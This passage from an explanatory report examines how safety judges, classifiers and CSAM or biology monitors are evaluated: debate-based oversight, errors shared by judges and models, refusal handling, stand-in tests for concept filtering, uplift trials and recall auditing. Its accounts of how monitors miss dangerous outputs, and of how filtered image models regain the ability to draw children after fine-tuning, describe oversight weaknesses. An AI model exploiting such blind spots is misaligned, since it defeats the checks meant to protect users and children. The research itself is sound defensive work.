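Much of the judges' accuracy in the hidden-text experiments came from checked quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also required debaters to copy quotations word for word, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) instructed judges in its reading tasks to distrust unchecked quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the model judge became less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. For forbidden material, the operator may have to do without quotations and rely on the arguments.

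How much a debater can safely quote to a human judge depends on the material. A moderator can read a few verified lines from a violent threat, or from the speech in an extremist video, without watching the video. In biology, a debater could safely quote much of a long answer, but the passage that proves the answer dangerous may be the one that nobody without clearance should read. A cleared expert could judge the debate and read only the quoted lines, which would reduce what the expert sees, but the judge would still need clearance.

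If one model argues that the person in a photograph is twelve and the other that she is an adult, software can't check either claim by matching exact words, because a photograph has no text to match. Showing the judge even a small part of the picture would expose the judge to some of the material. Another model could estimate the age, but the judge would then be relying on a third opinion instead of evidence. An authorised analyst could open the file and answer only the disputed question, which would at least spare the analyst the files on which the models agreed.

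The experiments support using two opposed models and letting each point to evidence that somebody can check, but not trusting a persuasive description of an image that nobody will open. They also didn't test debaters that had reason to deceive. Khan and colleagues used models already trained in ways that tend to make them honest, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

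### Errors that the judge and the model share

A judge similar to the chatbot it checks may be worst at detecting the harmful answers that most need a judge. Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests. It refuses 950 but doesn't detect the danger in the other 50 and answers them. If the judge learned about danger from similar data, it may miss 40 of the same 50. It will then report ten failures, a rate of 1% instead of the true 5%. Its verdicts will still be right in 960 of the 1,000 cases, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think it worked well.

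OpenAI had a related worry about a biology test that scored a model's DNA designs using predictions from a specialised program called BPNet, with no laboratory experiment to confirm the scores. It retired the test partly because it expected that, over time, it would become harder to tell real improvement from a model "simply mimicking mistakes" in BPNet's predictions. It prefers tests that use laboratory measurements. As safeguards, OpenAI trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous biology questions and separately trains classifiers to watch for them, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

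Shared errors are more serious when a company uses a judge's verdicts for training. If the judge wrongly approves one kind of dangerous answer, training will reward the chatbot for giving it, and the chatbot will produce more of those answers as its scores rise. A company that trains a chatbot with one judge should therefore test it with another, preferably one built by a different developer and trained on different data.

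Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Khan and colleagues had one model judge each debate three times and took the majority verdict, which cut the error rate from about 21% to about 17%. If the three verdicts had been independent, the majority would have been wrong only about 11% of the time. Voting achieved less than half of that improvement, presumably because the same model tends to misread the same transcript in the same way. When the judge heard from a single adviser instead of a debate, voting made the verdicts very slightly worse. Judges from different companies would probably do better, but they may still share some mistakes because much of the training data for all of them comes from the internet.

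Model judges also have biases that have little to do with the material. Khan and colleagues found that the judges favored longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Some of this is easy to correct. The researchers capped the length of arguments and ran each debate with the answers in both orders. But until somebody has tested a particular judge for these biases, they weaken the claim that machines apply a rule more consistently than people do.

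### Missing details and refusals

A person who sees only a description depends on the model to mention whatever matters. In the single-adviser experiments, human judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from an adviser with the wrong answer. In debates, they usually erred because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. A model describing a photograph can unintentionally make the same kind of omission. It may accurately describe a bedroom and a smiling teenager but leave out a detail an analyst could use to tell her age. It also can't mention that she is a known victim if it doesn't know.

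An operator can require every description to answer a fixed list of questions, such as how old each person appears and what the model could not make out. That would prevent many omissions, but only of details the list's authors thought to ask about. Having two models describe the same item separately would also help, since an expert could check any detail that appears in only one description.

Sometimes the model won't process the material. Safety training that stops a chatbot from discussing weapons can also stop it from grading other people's discussion of them. Anthropic found that even a model version without the usual safeguards refused or did poorly on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. If a judge tends to refuse the worst items and the operator leaves those out of the totals, the material will look safer than it is.

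One of OpenAI's capability tests shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect a score, although the refusals came from the model under test rather than a judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about practical problems in creating biological threats. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, to get a cautious upper limit, the score was 90%. These figures imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers and 6 mistakes. Leaving out the 16, as SecureBio does with refusals in its own capability tests, would give 86%. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, so the choice of method determines whether the model appears better or worse than the experts. When a judge refuses, similar care is needed, and the safest course is to count its refusals separately and send those items to an authorised expert.

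A machine judge that does not refuse CSAM would still leave the legal problem unsolved. A company that stores an illegal image possesses it even if only software opens the file, and sending the image to another company's model gives that company a copy. A machine judge would not help the developer with the untested image generator either, because making the image would itself be the crime. Machine judges are most useful to organisations that are already permitted to hold the material and want fewer of their staff to see it.

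### Known answers and uncertain cases

Nobody can tell how accurate a judge is without labels from someone who looked. This is true even of a judge that works from written rules, since its makers need to know whether it reads them as the experts intended. *Case as Judge* acknowledges that its performance depends on how accurate, balanced, comprehensive and current its library of past decisions is. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that judges given only the rules have a similar weakness, because they interpret a post through past language and its context and may misread words that a community has since started to use differently.

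A machine judge still needs some human labels, but far fewer than a team of human moderators would have to produce. Experts can label a few hundred items once, and an operator can mix them into the judge's ordinary work without identifying them as tests. If the judge flags 190 of 200 planted items that experts consider dangerous, its recall on items of that kind is about 95%. If it flags only 170 after a change to the rules or the model, the operator knows something has gone wrong without anyone having to look at new material.

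OpenAI tests its biology and cybersecurity monitor on a set of this sort, though offline. The set combines difficult examples from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the monitor to catch, and invented examples of behaviour that the company has not yet seen. Subject experts validated the set. Planted items become less useful with age and don't test for kinds of misuse that the experts left out, so estimating what a judge misses in live traffic requires other methods. For CSAM, only a body that may lawfully hold the images could run the test.

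An operator can also let the machine judge decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to an expert. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges gave a confidence level with each verdict. Verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. At that rate, a moderation service would send about a third of its items to experts. That is a lot, but the share would probably be lower in practice because most real uploads are much easier to judge than those questions.

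The method works less well with a model as the judge, because models are often confident when they are wrong. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the judges in the study, was sometimes more than 98% sure of its verdict even when swapping the order of the answers had reversed it. Disagreement between judges is another useful signal for sending an item to an expert. But neither signal appears when all the judges confidently make the same mistake, so experts also need to look at some of the items on which the judges confidently agree.

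## Do results on stand-ins carry over to the real material?

A developer might test an age detector on lawful holiday photographs to estimate how well it would work on abuse images. A good score justifies confidence only if the two sets of images are about equally hard for the detector, vary in the same ways, and cause mistakes for the same reasons.

The detector's mistakes on the stand-ins need to have the same causes as its mistakes on the real material. Suppose the detector finds 90% of the children in the holiday photographs and, by coincidence, 90% of the children in abuse images. It misses children in the photographs because the pictures are blurred, and those in the abuse images because their faces are out of frame. If the developer fixes the problem with blur, the score on the photographs may rise to 97% while the score on abuse images stays at 90%.

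Confirming these conditions requires measuring results on both the lawful stand-in and the real material at least once, which few people have done. Where that is impossible, researchers have to work out which parts of the real task the stand-in shares.

### A child wearing glasses

OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to keep pictures of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content, so that an image model cannot learn to combine the two. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, accepted at a leading computer-security conference for 2026, tests whether such filtering works. Cretu's team removed pictures of children from the training data, kept pictures of glasses, and checked whether the resulting models could still draw a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses as the stand-in because, like nudity, glasses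 can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes the person for a child.

The team first needed software to find pictures of children, so they compared more than 20 methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches of captions for words such as "toddler". On 10,000 labelled pictures of people, the best method used both the picture and its caption and found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child. It also flagged 35% of the pictures that didn't, so about two in three of its flags were wrong. The best picture-only method found 87.9%, and the best caption-only method found 58.8%. In a dataset of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, a method that found 93.9% of those would miss about 8.5 million.

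Cretu and colleagues then trained two pairs of image models from scratch. In each pair, one model learned from a full dataset and the other from a filtered copy. Both had the same design, starting values and order of pictures, so only the filtering could explain a difference between them. One pair used CC3M, which has 2.3 million captioned pictures from the web. The other used LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million pictures in which software had detected a face. Filtering removed just over a quarter of each dataset but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and almost 519,000 in LAION-Face.

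The researchers measured how much protection this gave by the smallest number of independent attempts, n, needed for at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For example, if a quarter of attempts succeed, n is 11.

Paid online raters scored each image from −3 (very confident that it didn't show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did), and an attempt counted as successful if its image scored above zero. The raters also estimated the child's age and said whether the image looked like a photograph or an artwork.

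With ordinary requests, the filtered models needed 12 attempts after training on CC3M and nine after training on LAION-Face. Automatically revising the requests reduced these figures to nine and seven. The formula implies that about 23% of images succeeded when 12 attempts were needed, and between 35% and 39% when seven were. Since an image takes seconds to make, someone could make a dozen attempts in minutes. The filtered models needed only a few more attempts than the unfiltered ones.

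Cretu and colleagues take the lower numbers for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering protects less as datasets grow, which would make it less effective for commercial models trained on billions of pictures. That is plausible, but the filter also caught a smaller share of the children in LAION-Face (87.3%), so dataset size may not explain all of the difference.

Filtering made the children in the images look older. Raters put their average age at 7.6 in images from the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 in images from the filtered version. The gap was almost the same for LAION-Face. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, but someone who wanted a picture of a young child would need more attempts than the main results suggest, so the filter may be slightly more useful than it seems.

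Much of this protection disappears if people can download a model and train it further. After the researchers trained the filtered models further on ordinary pictures of children, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The average age fell to 11.3 and 9.9. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to draw one particular child. That test covered only three child actors, with ten images of each from every model, and the five raters were all from the research team. It could easily have missed a moderate effect.

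To test whether a perfect filter would have protected these models, Cretu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. The model failed to draw the character from its name or from 20 written descriptions. After extra training on pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives "limited protection to closed-weight models", which people can use only through the developer's service, "and no protection to open-weight models", which people can download and alter.

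The researchers acknowledge the limits of using images of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. Every successful image contained a face, and the children were dressed. Offenders may want particular poses, or may leave out faces so that nobody can identify the child, but the test covered neither case. The researchers think CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and they cannot check whether the two are equally hard for a model to generate, because generating CSAM is illegal where they work.

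They also doubt that counting attempts could prove a filter good enough, since offenders are highly motivated, may share the cost of computing and can wait days for a result. They suggest, as an example of a strict standard, that success should take 20 years. At ten seconds an image, that is enough time for about 63 million attempts, and the success rate would have to be below one in 21 million. No test that depends on human raters could measure a rate that low.

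The filter's failure still carries over to CSAM quite well, because the filter acts on pictures of children and has nothing to do with glasses. It was meant to stop the model from learning to draw children, and it didn't. This doesn't prove that the filtered models could produce CSAM, which also depends on what they learned about sexual content. Removing sexual content as well would add another barrier, which the glasses test could not measure because the researchers deliberately left glasses in the data. A company that runs its own service can also check users' requests and the finished images, but the study tested only filtering.

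### Written biology tests and laboratory trials

In biology the usual stand-in is an exam. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as specialists did. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. By July 2026 leading models scored about 52%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

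Models also do well on longer computer tasks. Leading models match or beat experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which requires both biology and programming. In a physical check on that work, a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA using instructions that a model wrote and ran.

People with little training do much better on written tasks with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the information the models could provide.

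The largest published trial in a real laboratory found a much smaller benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

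Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The team had planned for rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a ratio of about 2.1. The interval includes that ratio, so the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to detect.

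Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

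*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing figures such as Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 and the laboratory team's 1.42. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, while the laboratory team measured finished work that depended on many answers and a good deal of handling. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that written tests exaggerate the benefit threefold. The review recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, doing the physical work, and recovering from a failure.

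One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practising and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to hold a pipette. But more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on such skill.

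Bad advice also seems to have mattered. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

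The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than the 21% (12 out of 56) that the original figures implied. The true rate for novices in general may be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at hands-on work. Even so, many participants failed at a choice that somebody could make entirely on a computer. The models had done well on questions that experts wrote in precise technical language, but novices ask vaguer questions and, as Hong and colleagues point out, may not notice when an answer is wrong.

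This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in AISI's own research, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

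The trial was also a stand-in. Participants made a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory, with materials supplied and the work divided into separate tasks. A real attacker would have a harder job, because they would have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and put the whole process together. But they might have more than eight weeks.

As a test, planning an attack falls between sitting an exam and working in a laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had help from a model, and others had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. Plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level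 ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons. Good instructions therefore did not reliably lead to better plans.

Newer tests try to use less tidy material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that existing tests, which rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Police officers in Brazil had made a similar complaint about the "magazine-like" bedrooms in public photograph collections.

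### Detectors tested on real abuse images

Few tests of this kind have been published, because only a police force, a hotline or a similar body can run them. Three scores help in interpreting one properly: the score of a detector trained on stand-ins when tested on other stand-ins, its score on real material, and the score on real material of a similar detector trained on real material. The drop from the first score to the second shows how much the lawful test on stand-ins overstated the detector's performance. The gap between the second and third shows how much training on real examples would help.

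Coelho and colleagues measured how well results on public photographs carry over to police pictures, for the easier task of recognising rooms. When given examples from public photographs, their model scored 26 points lower on police pictures than on public ones. Giving it a handful of police pictures of each type of room recovered 20 of those points. Recognising rooms differs from recognising abuse, but the police pictures were hard for reasons such as poor light and clutter, which would also cause problems for other software.

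The explicit-content detectors that Gutfeter and colleagues tested at the Polish hotline show a similar gap. Training on lawful pictures improved on a baseline that calls every picture explicit, but only by about a quarter as much as training on hotline material did. The team had argued that some of what a model learns from adult pornography carries over to abuse images, but not enough to represent them fully.

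Neither experiment tested a complete abuse detector trained only on lawful material. Some systems that combine age and nudity models have done well in preliminary tests on police files, so a large drop may not be inevitable. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a system of this type that uses face detection, apparent-age estimation and an adult-content classifier. Its developers want more validation before anyone uses it in real investigations.

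A modest drop in performance can do a lot of harm when a system is meant to miss almost nothing. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (2025) explains that police tools often aim for a recall of about 99%. Mistaking a child for an adult leaves abuse undetected, while the opposite mistake only takes up some of an officer's time. The developer has to set a threshold that gives that recall, and usually does so using lawful pictures.

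Suppose a detector's scores for lawful pictures of children follow a bell curve, and its threshold is low enough to catch 99% of them. If its scores for abuse images have the same spread but average one standard deviation lower, the same threshold catches only about 91% of those images, though the detector would still catch 99% in a test on lawful pictures. An authorised expert could discover the drop by testing 300 real images, because the detector would miss about 28 instead of the expected three. The police or hotline could then lower the threshold on their own copy without giving the developer any images.

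### What a pass or a failure justifies

A developer can usually learn more from a failure on a stand-in than from a pass, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose half of all safeguards work on forbidden material, and a lawful test on a stand-in passes 95% of them. The test also passes 60% of the safeguards that don't work, because it leaves out the cases in which they fail. A safeguard that passes then has a 61% chance of working, up from 50%, while one that fails the test has only an 11% chance. If a more realistic stand-in passed only 20% of the safeguards that don't work, a safeguard that passed would have an 83% chance of working.

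If a company's filtered model can still draw children wearing glasses, the company should stop counting the filter as protection against CSAM. It can decide this without running an illegal test. If the model can't draw them, the company would first have to check that an otherwise identical unfiltered model can, since a small or badly trained model might fail even without the filter. The result still wouldn't cover images without faces, or what offenders could do with a downloaded copy of the model.

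On tests of dangerous knowledge, a high score is the worrying result, but a low score is more informative, as Li and colleagues argued about their own benchmark. A developer can still reasonably add safeguards in response to a high score, because better evidence takes so long to collect. The laboratory trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when some of the tested models were already out of date.

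## Can missed cases be counted by sampling?

A company that doubts its tests on stand-ins can instead check how its detector handled real uploads. Suppose a million items pass through a platform and 100 of them are bad. The detector flags 200 items, of which 80 are bad, so the other 20 bad items are among the 999,800 it let through. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%, but only someone who knew the total number of bad items could calculate the recall.

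Staff who open the 200 flagged items learn the precision exactly. If they calculated recall from the same review, they would get 100% even if the system had missed 20,000 bad items, because the only bad items they would know about are the 80 it flagged.

### Verification bias

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy settles whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in men below it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

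In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for verification bias. It requires confirming whether at least some of the people who tested negative have the disease. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that, for each test result, the method uses the proportion of verified people who have the disease to estimate how many of the unverified people with that result have it.

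Suppose staff on the platform also open 150,000 randomly chosen unflagged items and find three bad ones. The system caught 80 of the 83 bad items they have opened, an apparent recall of 96%. Begg and Greenes's method scales the three misses up to all 999,800 unflagged items, which gives 20 misses and the correct recall of 80%.

The method assumes that, among items with the same result, bad items are as likely to be checked as others. Random selection ensures this, but relying on users' reports does not. If users reported 500 unflagged items and five were bad, the method would apply that 1% rate to everything the system let through and estimate about 10,000 misses and a recall below 1%. An analyst could treat reported and unreported items as separate groups, but somebody would still have to check some unreported items.

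Even with random selection, recall estimates are unreliable when there are few misses to find, as in the PSA paper's simulations. An audit of 150,000 items would find three misses on average, but it could easily find one or six, which would give an estimated recall of 92% or 67%. About one such audit in 20 would find none and give an estimated recall of 100%.

### How many items an auditor must open

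With 20 misses among 999,800 unflagged items, each random pick has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a miss. If that chance is p, the probability that n picks all fail to find a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so the auditor needs about 150,000 picks for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Never picking the same item twice reduces the number of picks needed by about 7%.

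An auditor with a smaller budget might open 10,000 items, and would find no misses about 82% of the time. Finding none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 misses in total and a recall as low as 21% (80 out of 380). A company could truthfully announce that it had audited 10,000 items and found no misses, even though the audit could not distinguish a recall of 21% from 100%.

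Measuring recall precisely is much harder than finding a single miss. Even if the auditor opened half of the unflagged items, the estimate of recall would typically fall between 73% and 88%.

Reviewing 150,000 items at 30 seconds each would take 1,250 hours, or nearly eight months of one person's working time. On average only three of the items would be bad, so the audit would mostly invade the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong. The company could instead check 10,000 items a month for 15 months. But it could combine the results only if the system and the uploads stayed much the same throughout, and offenders change what they upload.

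### Sampling by score

The auditor can find a miss with far fewer looks if most misses scored just below the threshold. Suppose 18 of the 20 are in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged items, a group of 9,998. About one item in 555 there is a miss, so about 1,660 random looks within the group give the same 95% chance of finding one, roughly a ninetieth of the original number.

If the auditor opened the whole group, they would find all 18 misses, and the company would know that its recall was at most 82% (80 out of 98). This takes about as many looks as the random audit of 10,000, which would probably have found nothing.

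The other two misses are among 989,802 lower-scoring items, and the auditor would have to open about 770,000 of those for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling by score therefore gives a useful upper limit on recall but hardly improves the lower limit. If the auditor opened another 10,000 lower-scoring items and found no misses, the group could still contain about 300, and recall could still be about 20%.

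To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor has to weight each one by the number of items it represents. If the auditor opens 1,660 of the top 9,998, each miss found there counts as about six. If the auditor opens only 1,000 of the rest, each miss found there counts as about 990, and a single one would reduce the estimated recall from 82% to 7%. An estimate that one item can change this much is not very useful, but the auditor can't safely ignore the low-scoring items either. A detector may give its lowest scores to a new kind of abuse image because it has never learned to recognise that kind.

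### Planted items and second detectors

Operators can also check machine judges with planted items, which doesn't require anyone to view more material. If the system flags 160 of 200 planted bad items, its recall on items of that kind is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. This is a tighter estimate than the random audit of half the platform would give. For CSAM, the planted items would probably come from an existing collection, which the classifier's makers may also have used for training. The classifier could then do well on the planted pictures and badly on new ones.

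Another method compares two detectors, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a second detector finds 50 bad items, 40 of which the first detector also flagged. If the two work independently, those 50 are a fair sample of all the bad items, and the first detector's recall is about 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the second detector has a precision of 40%, it flagged 125 items in total. Staff have already seen at least 40 of these, so they would have to open at most 85 more.

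However, detectors trained on similar pictures are unlikely to be independent. If they share blind spots, the first might have flagged 48 of the 50, and its estimated recall would be 96%. That estimate would be too high, which is more dangerous for a safety system than an estimate that is too low.

User reports are a more independent source for public posts, but not for private messages between two offenders. Whatever the source, any bad items the first detector overlooked are real misses, so they set a reliable upper limit on recall. The original example had ten such misses, so recall could be at most 89% (80 out of 90).

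### A few human labels and many machine labels

A machine judge could label all 999,800 unflagged items without anybody looking at them, but it would make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for those mistakes. The machine labels every item, and people label a small sample. The method then adjusts the machine's overall result by the average difference between the human and machine labels in the sample. This works even with a poor machine judge, provided that the sample is random, the human labels are right, and the judge was not trained on them.

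Correcting a machine judge's count with a random sample helps most when bad items are fairly common. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 answers from an adversarial test of a chatbot, and a machine judge calls 20% of them dangerous. Experts read 400 at random and find that the judge wrongly called eight dangerous and missed 24 dangerous ones. The judge therefore undercounted by 16 out of 400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24%, give or take 2.7 percentage points. Without the machine labels, experts would have to read about 930 answers to get an equally precise estimate.

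The developer can use this estimate to calculate the recall of a separate monitor. If the monitor flagged 18,000 of an estimated 24,000 dangerous answers, its recall is about 75%. Given the uncertainty in the total, recall could be between 67% and 85%.

The method is much less useful on the platform, where misses are extremely rare. Suppose the machine judge calls 60 of the unflagged items bad, is right about 15 of them, and overlooks five other bad items. With 45 false alarms and five oversights, it has made 50 mistakes when only 20 items are bad. The basic correction would then be noisier than an estimate that ignored the machine. A later version of the method gives the machine labels less weight, but would reduce the number of looks needed by only about 19%. The auditor would do better to open the 60 items, which would reveal 15 misses and leave five among the remaining 999,740.

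### Samples that an auditor may not draw

All these methods except planting require somebody to open items from the live system, and outside auditors are not allowed to open some kinds of material. A random sample of 150,000 uploads has a 95% chance of containing CSAM, so an auditor who took it away would very probably possess illegal images. The platform's staff could open the items on its premises and give the auditor only the counts, but then the auditor would have to trust their labels. A police officer or hotline analyst could check some of those labels.

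Even the platform cannot sample end-to-end encrypted messages. It may be able to sample other private messages, but having a person read thousands of conversations from users who are not suspected of anything is arguably more intrusive than the software being tested. The same objection applies to auditing a biology monitor on a chatbot, because experts who could recognise a dangerous answer would have to read a great many ordinary private conversations to find one.

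### Britain's accuracy standards

Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit a detection tool against minimum standards of accuracy before Ofcom can order a platform to use it, according to Ofcom's annual report on this power (2026). The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

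The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (May 2026) relies on an audit of documents. Developers answer questions about their tool, and an assessor awards five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. A tool needs at least 80% of the available points for performance metrics and 40% for every other objective. It also needs 60% on each of four principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability) and 60% overall.

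The 80% is a score for the quality of the evidence, and the draft sets no minimum recall. In the sample questions Ofcom published with the draft, the only mandatory metric is the false positive rate, the share of innocent items that a tool flags. Recall is one of several optional metrics, though a developer would have to report all the relevant ones to get full marks.

The false positive rate is much easier to measure than recall. In the worked example it is 120 out of 999,900, or 0.012%, and even 300 undiscovered misses would barely change it. It also looks far better than the system's 40% precision. A tool that flagged nothing would have a false positive rate of zero, although the draft requires test results showing that the tool can detect the relevant material.

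Ofcom describes accreditation as a safeguard to reduce the risk that a tool wrongly flags lawful content. Putting false alarms first makes sense for that purpose, since the government would be compelling platforms to use the tool. But it could also compel them to use a tool that misses most of the abuse.

Ofcom had considered a second stage that would have measured recall directly. In the independent tests it outlined in December 2024, Ofcom or a contractor would have run competing tools on the same hidden data, including real illegal material that might have come from the police. The data would have contained a higher share of illegal items than most platforms do, which makes recall much easier to measure. With 500 real abuse images, testers could estimate a recall of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. Ofcom recognised that such images might have few sources and that developers might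 already have trained on many of them. As one remedy, it suggested further testing on material collected after a developer submitted its tool.

Ofcom's *Legal framework impact assessment and glossary* confirms that its final advice did not include these tests. In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), the consultancy PUBLIC estimated that a scheme with independent testing would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million to set up, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for the audit alone. The scheme would also have needed secure facilities and formal agreements with organisations that could lawfully supply illegal material.

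The National Crime Agency, which leads British work against serious crime, told Ofcom that testing every tool on the same data, including real CSAM, could help build trust. It also wanted the data to have a stated ratio of harmless to illegal items. This ratio doesn't affect recall, but it strongly affects precision. The system in the worked example would have almost 100% precision on a test set with 500 items of each kind, compared with 40% on the platform.

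Ofcom replied that even if it required developers to use particular data, it could not easily tell whether they had run the tests honestly. That seems a better argument for independent testing than for letting each developer choose its own data.

The draft also makes an allowance for developers who had no access to the data behind their tools. If they have a valid reason for being unable to provide evidence, the assessor can leave certain objectives out of the score, including comparison with expert judgment and checks for bias. Without this allowance, the law on CSAM could prevent a careful developer from ever qualifying. But the allowance also means that a tool may be assessed on fewer objectives because nobody on its team could look at its mistakes.

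Ofcom may still arrange independent tests on a particular platform before ordering it to use an accredited tool. Ofcom acknowledges that suitable technology may not exist yet.

### Error rates reported to the EU

The EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages requires companies to report their false alarms but not the cases they miss. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers five companies and shows that even the false-alarm figures are hard to compare.

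| Company | Error rate in 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after users appealed |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Successful appeals against account restrictions |
| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | None | Too little data, according to the company |

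Google's figure implies a precision of about 99.5% for its hash matching. Yubo, a social app, was trying to detect new material and grooming, which are much harder to recognise, so its higher error rate doesn't show that its software is worse.

Meta's figure is also hard to verify, because it counts only mistakes found through appeals. Users appealed about 76,900 decisions, or 5% of the total, and Meta reversed about 2.3% of those appealed. If the decisions nobody appealed were wrong just as often, the overall error rate would be 2.3%, almost 20 times the reported rate. People wrongly accused are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate may well be between the two.

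The Commission had found similar inconsistencies in its first report, in 2023. It has since issued a standard reporting form, but none of the companies used it for 2024, arguing that it had appeared too late in the reporting period. Google said it monitored recall as well as precision, but the Commission's report contains no recall figure for any of the five companies.

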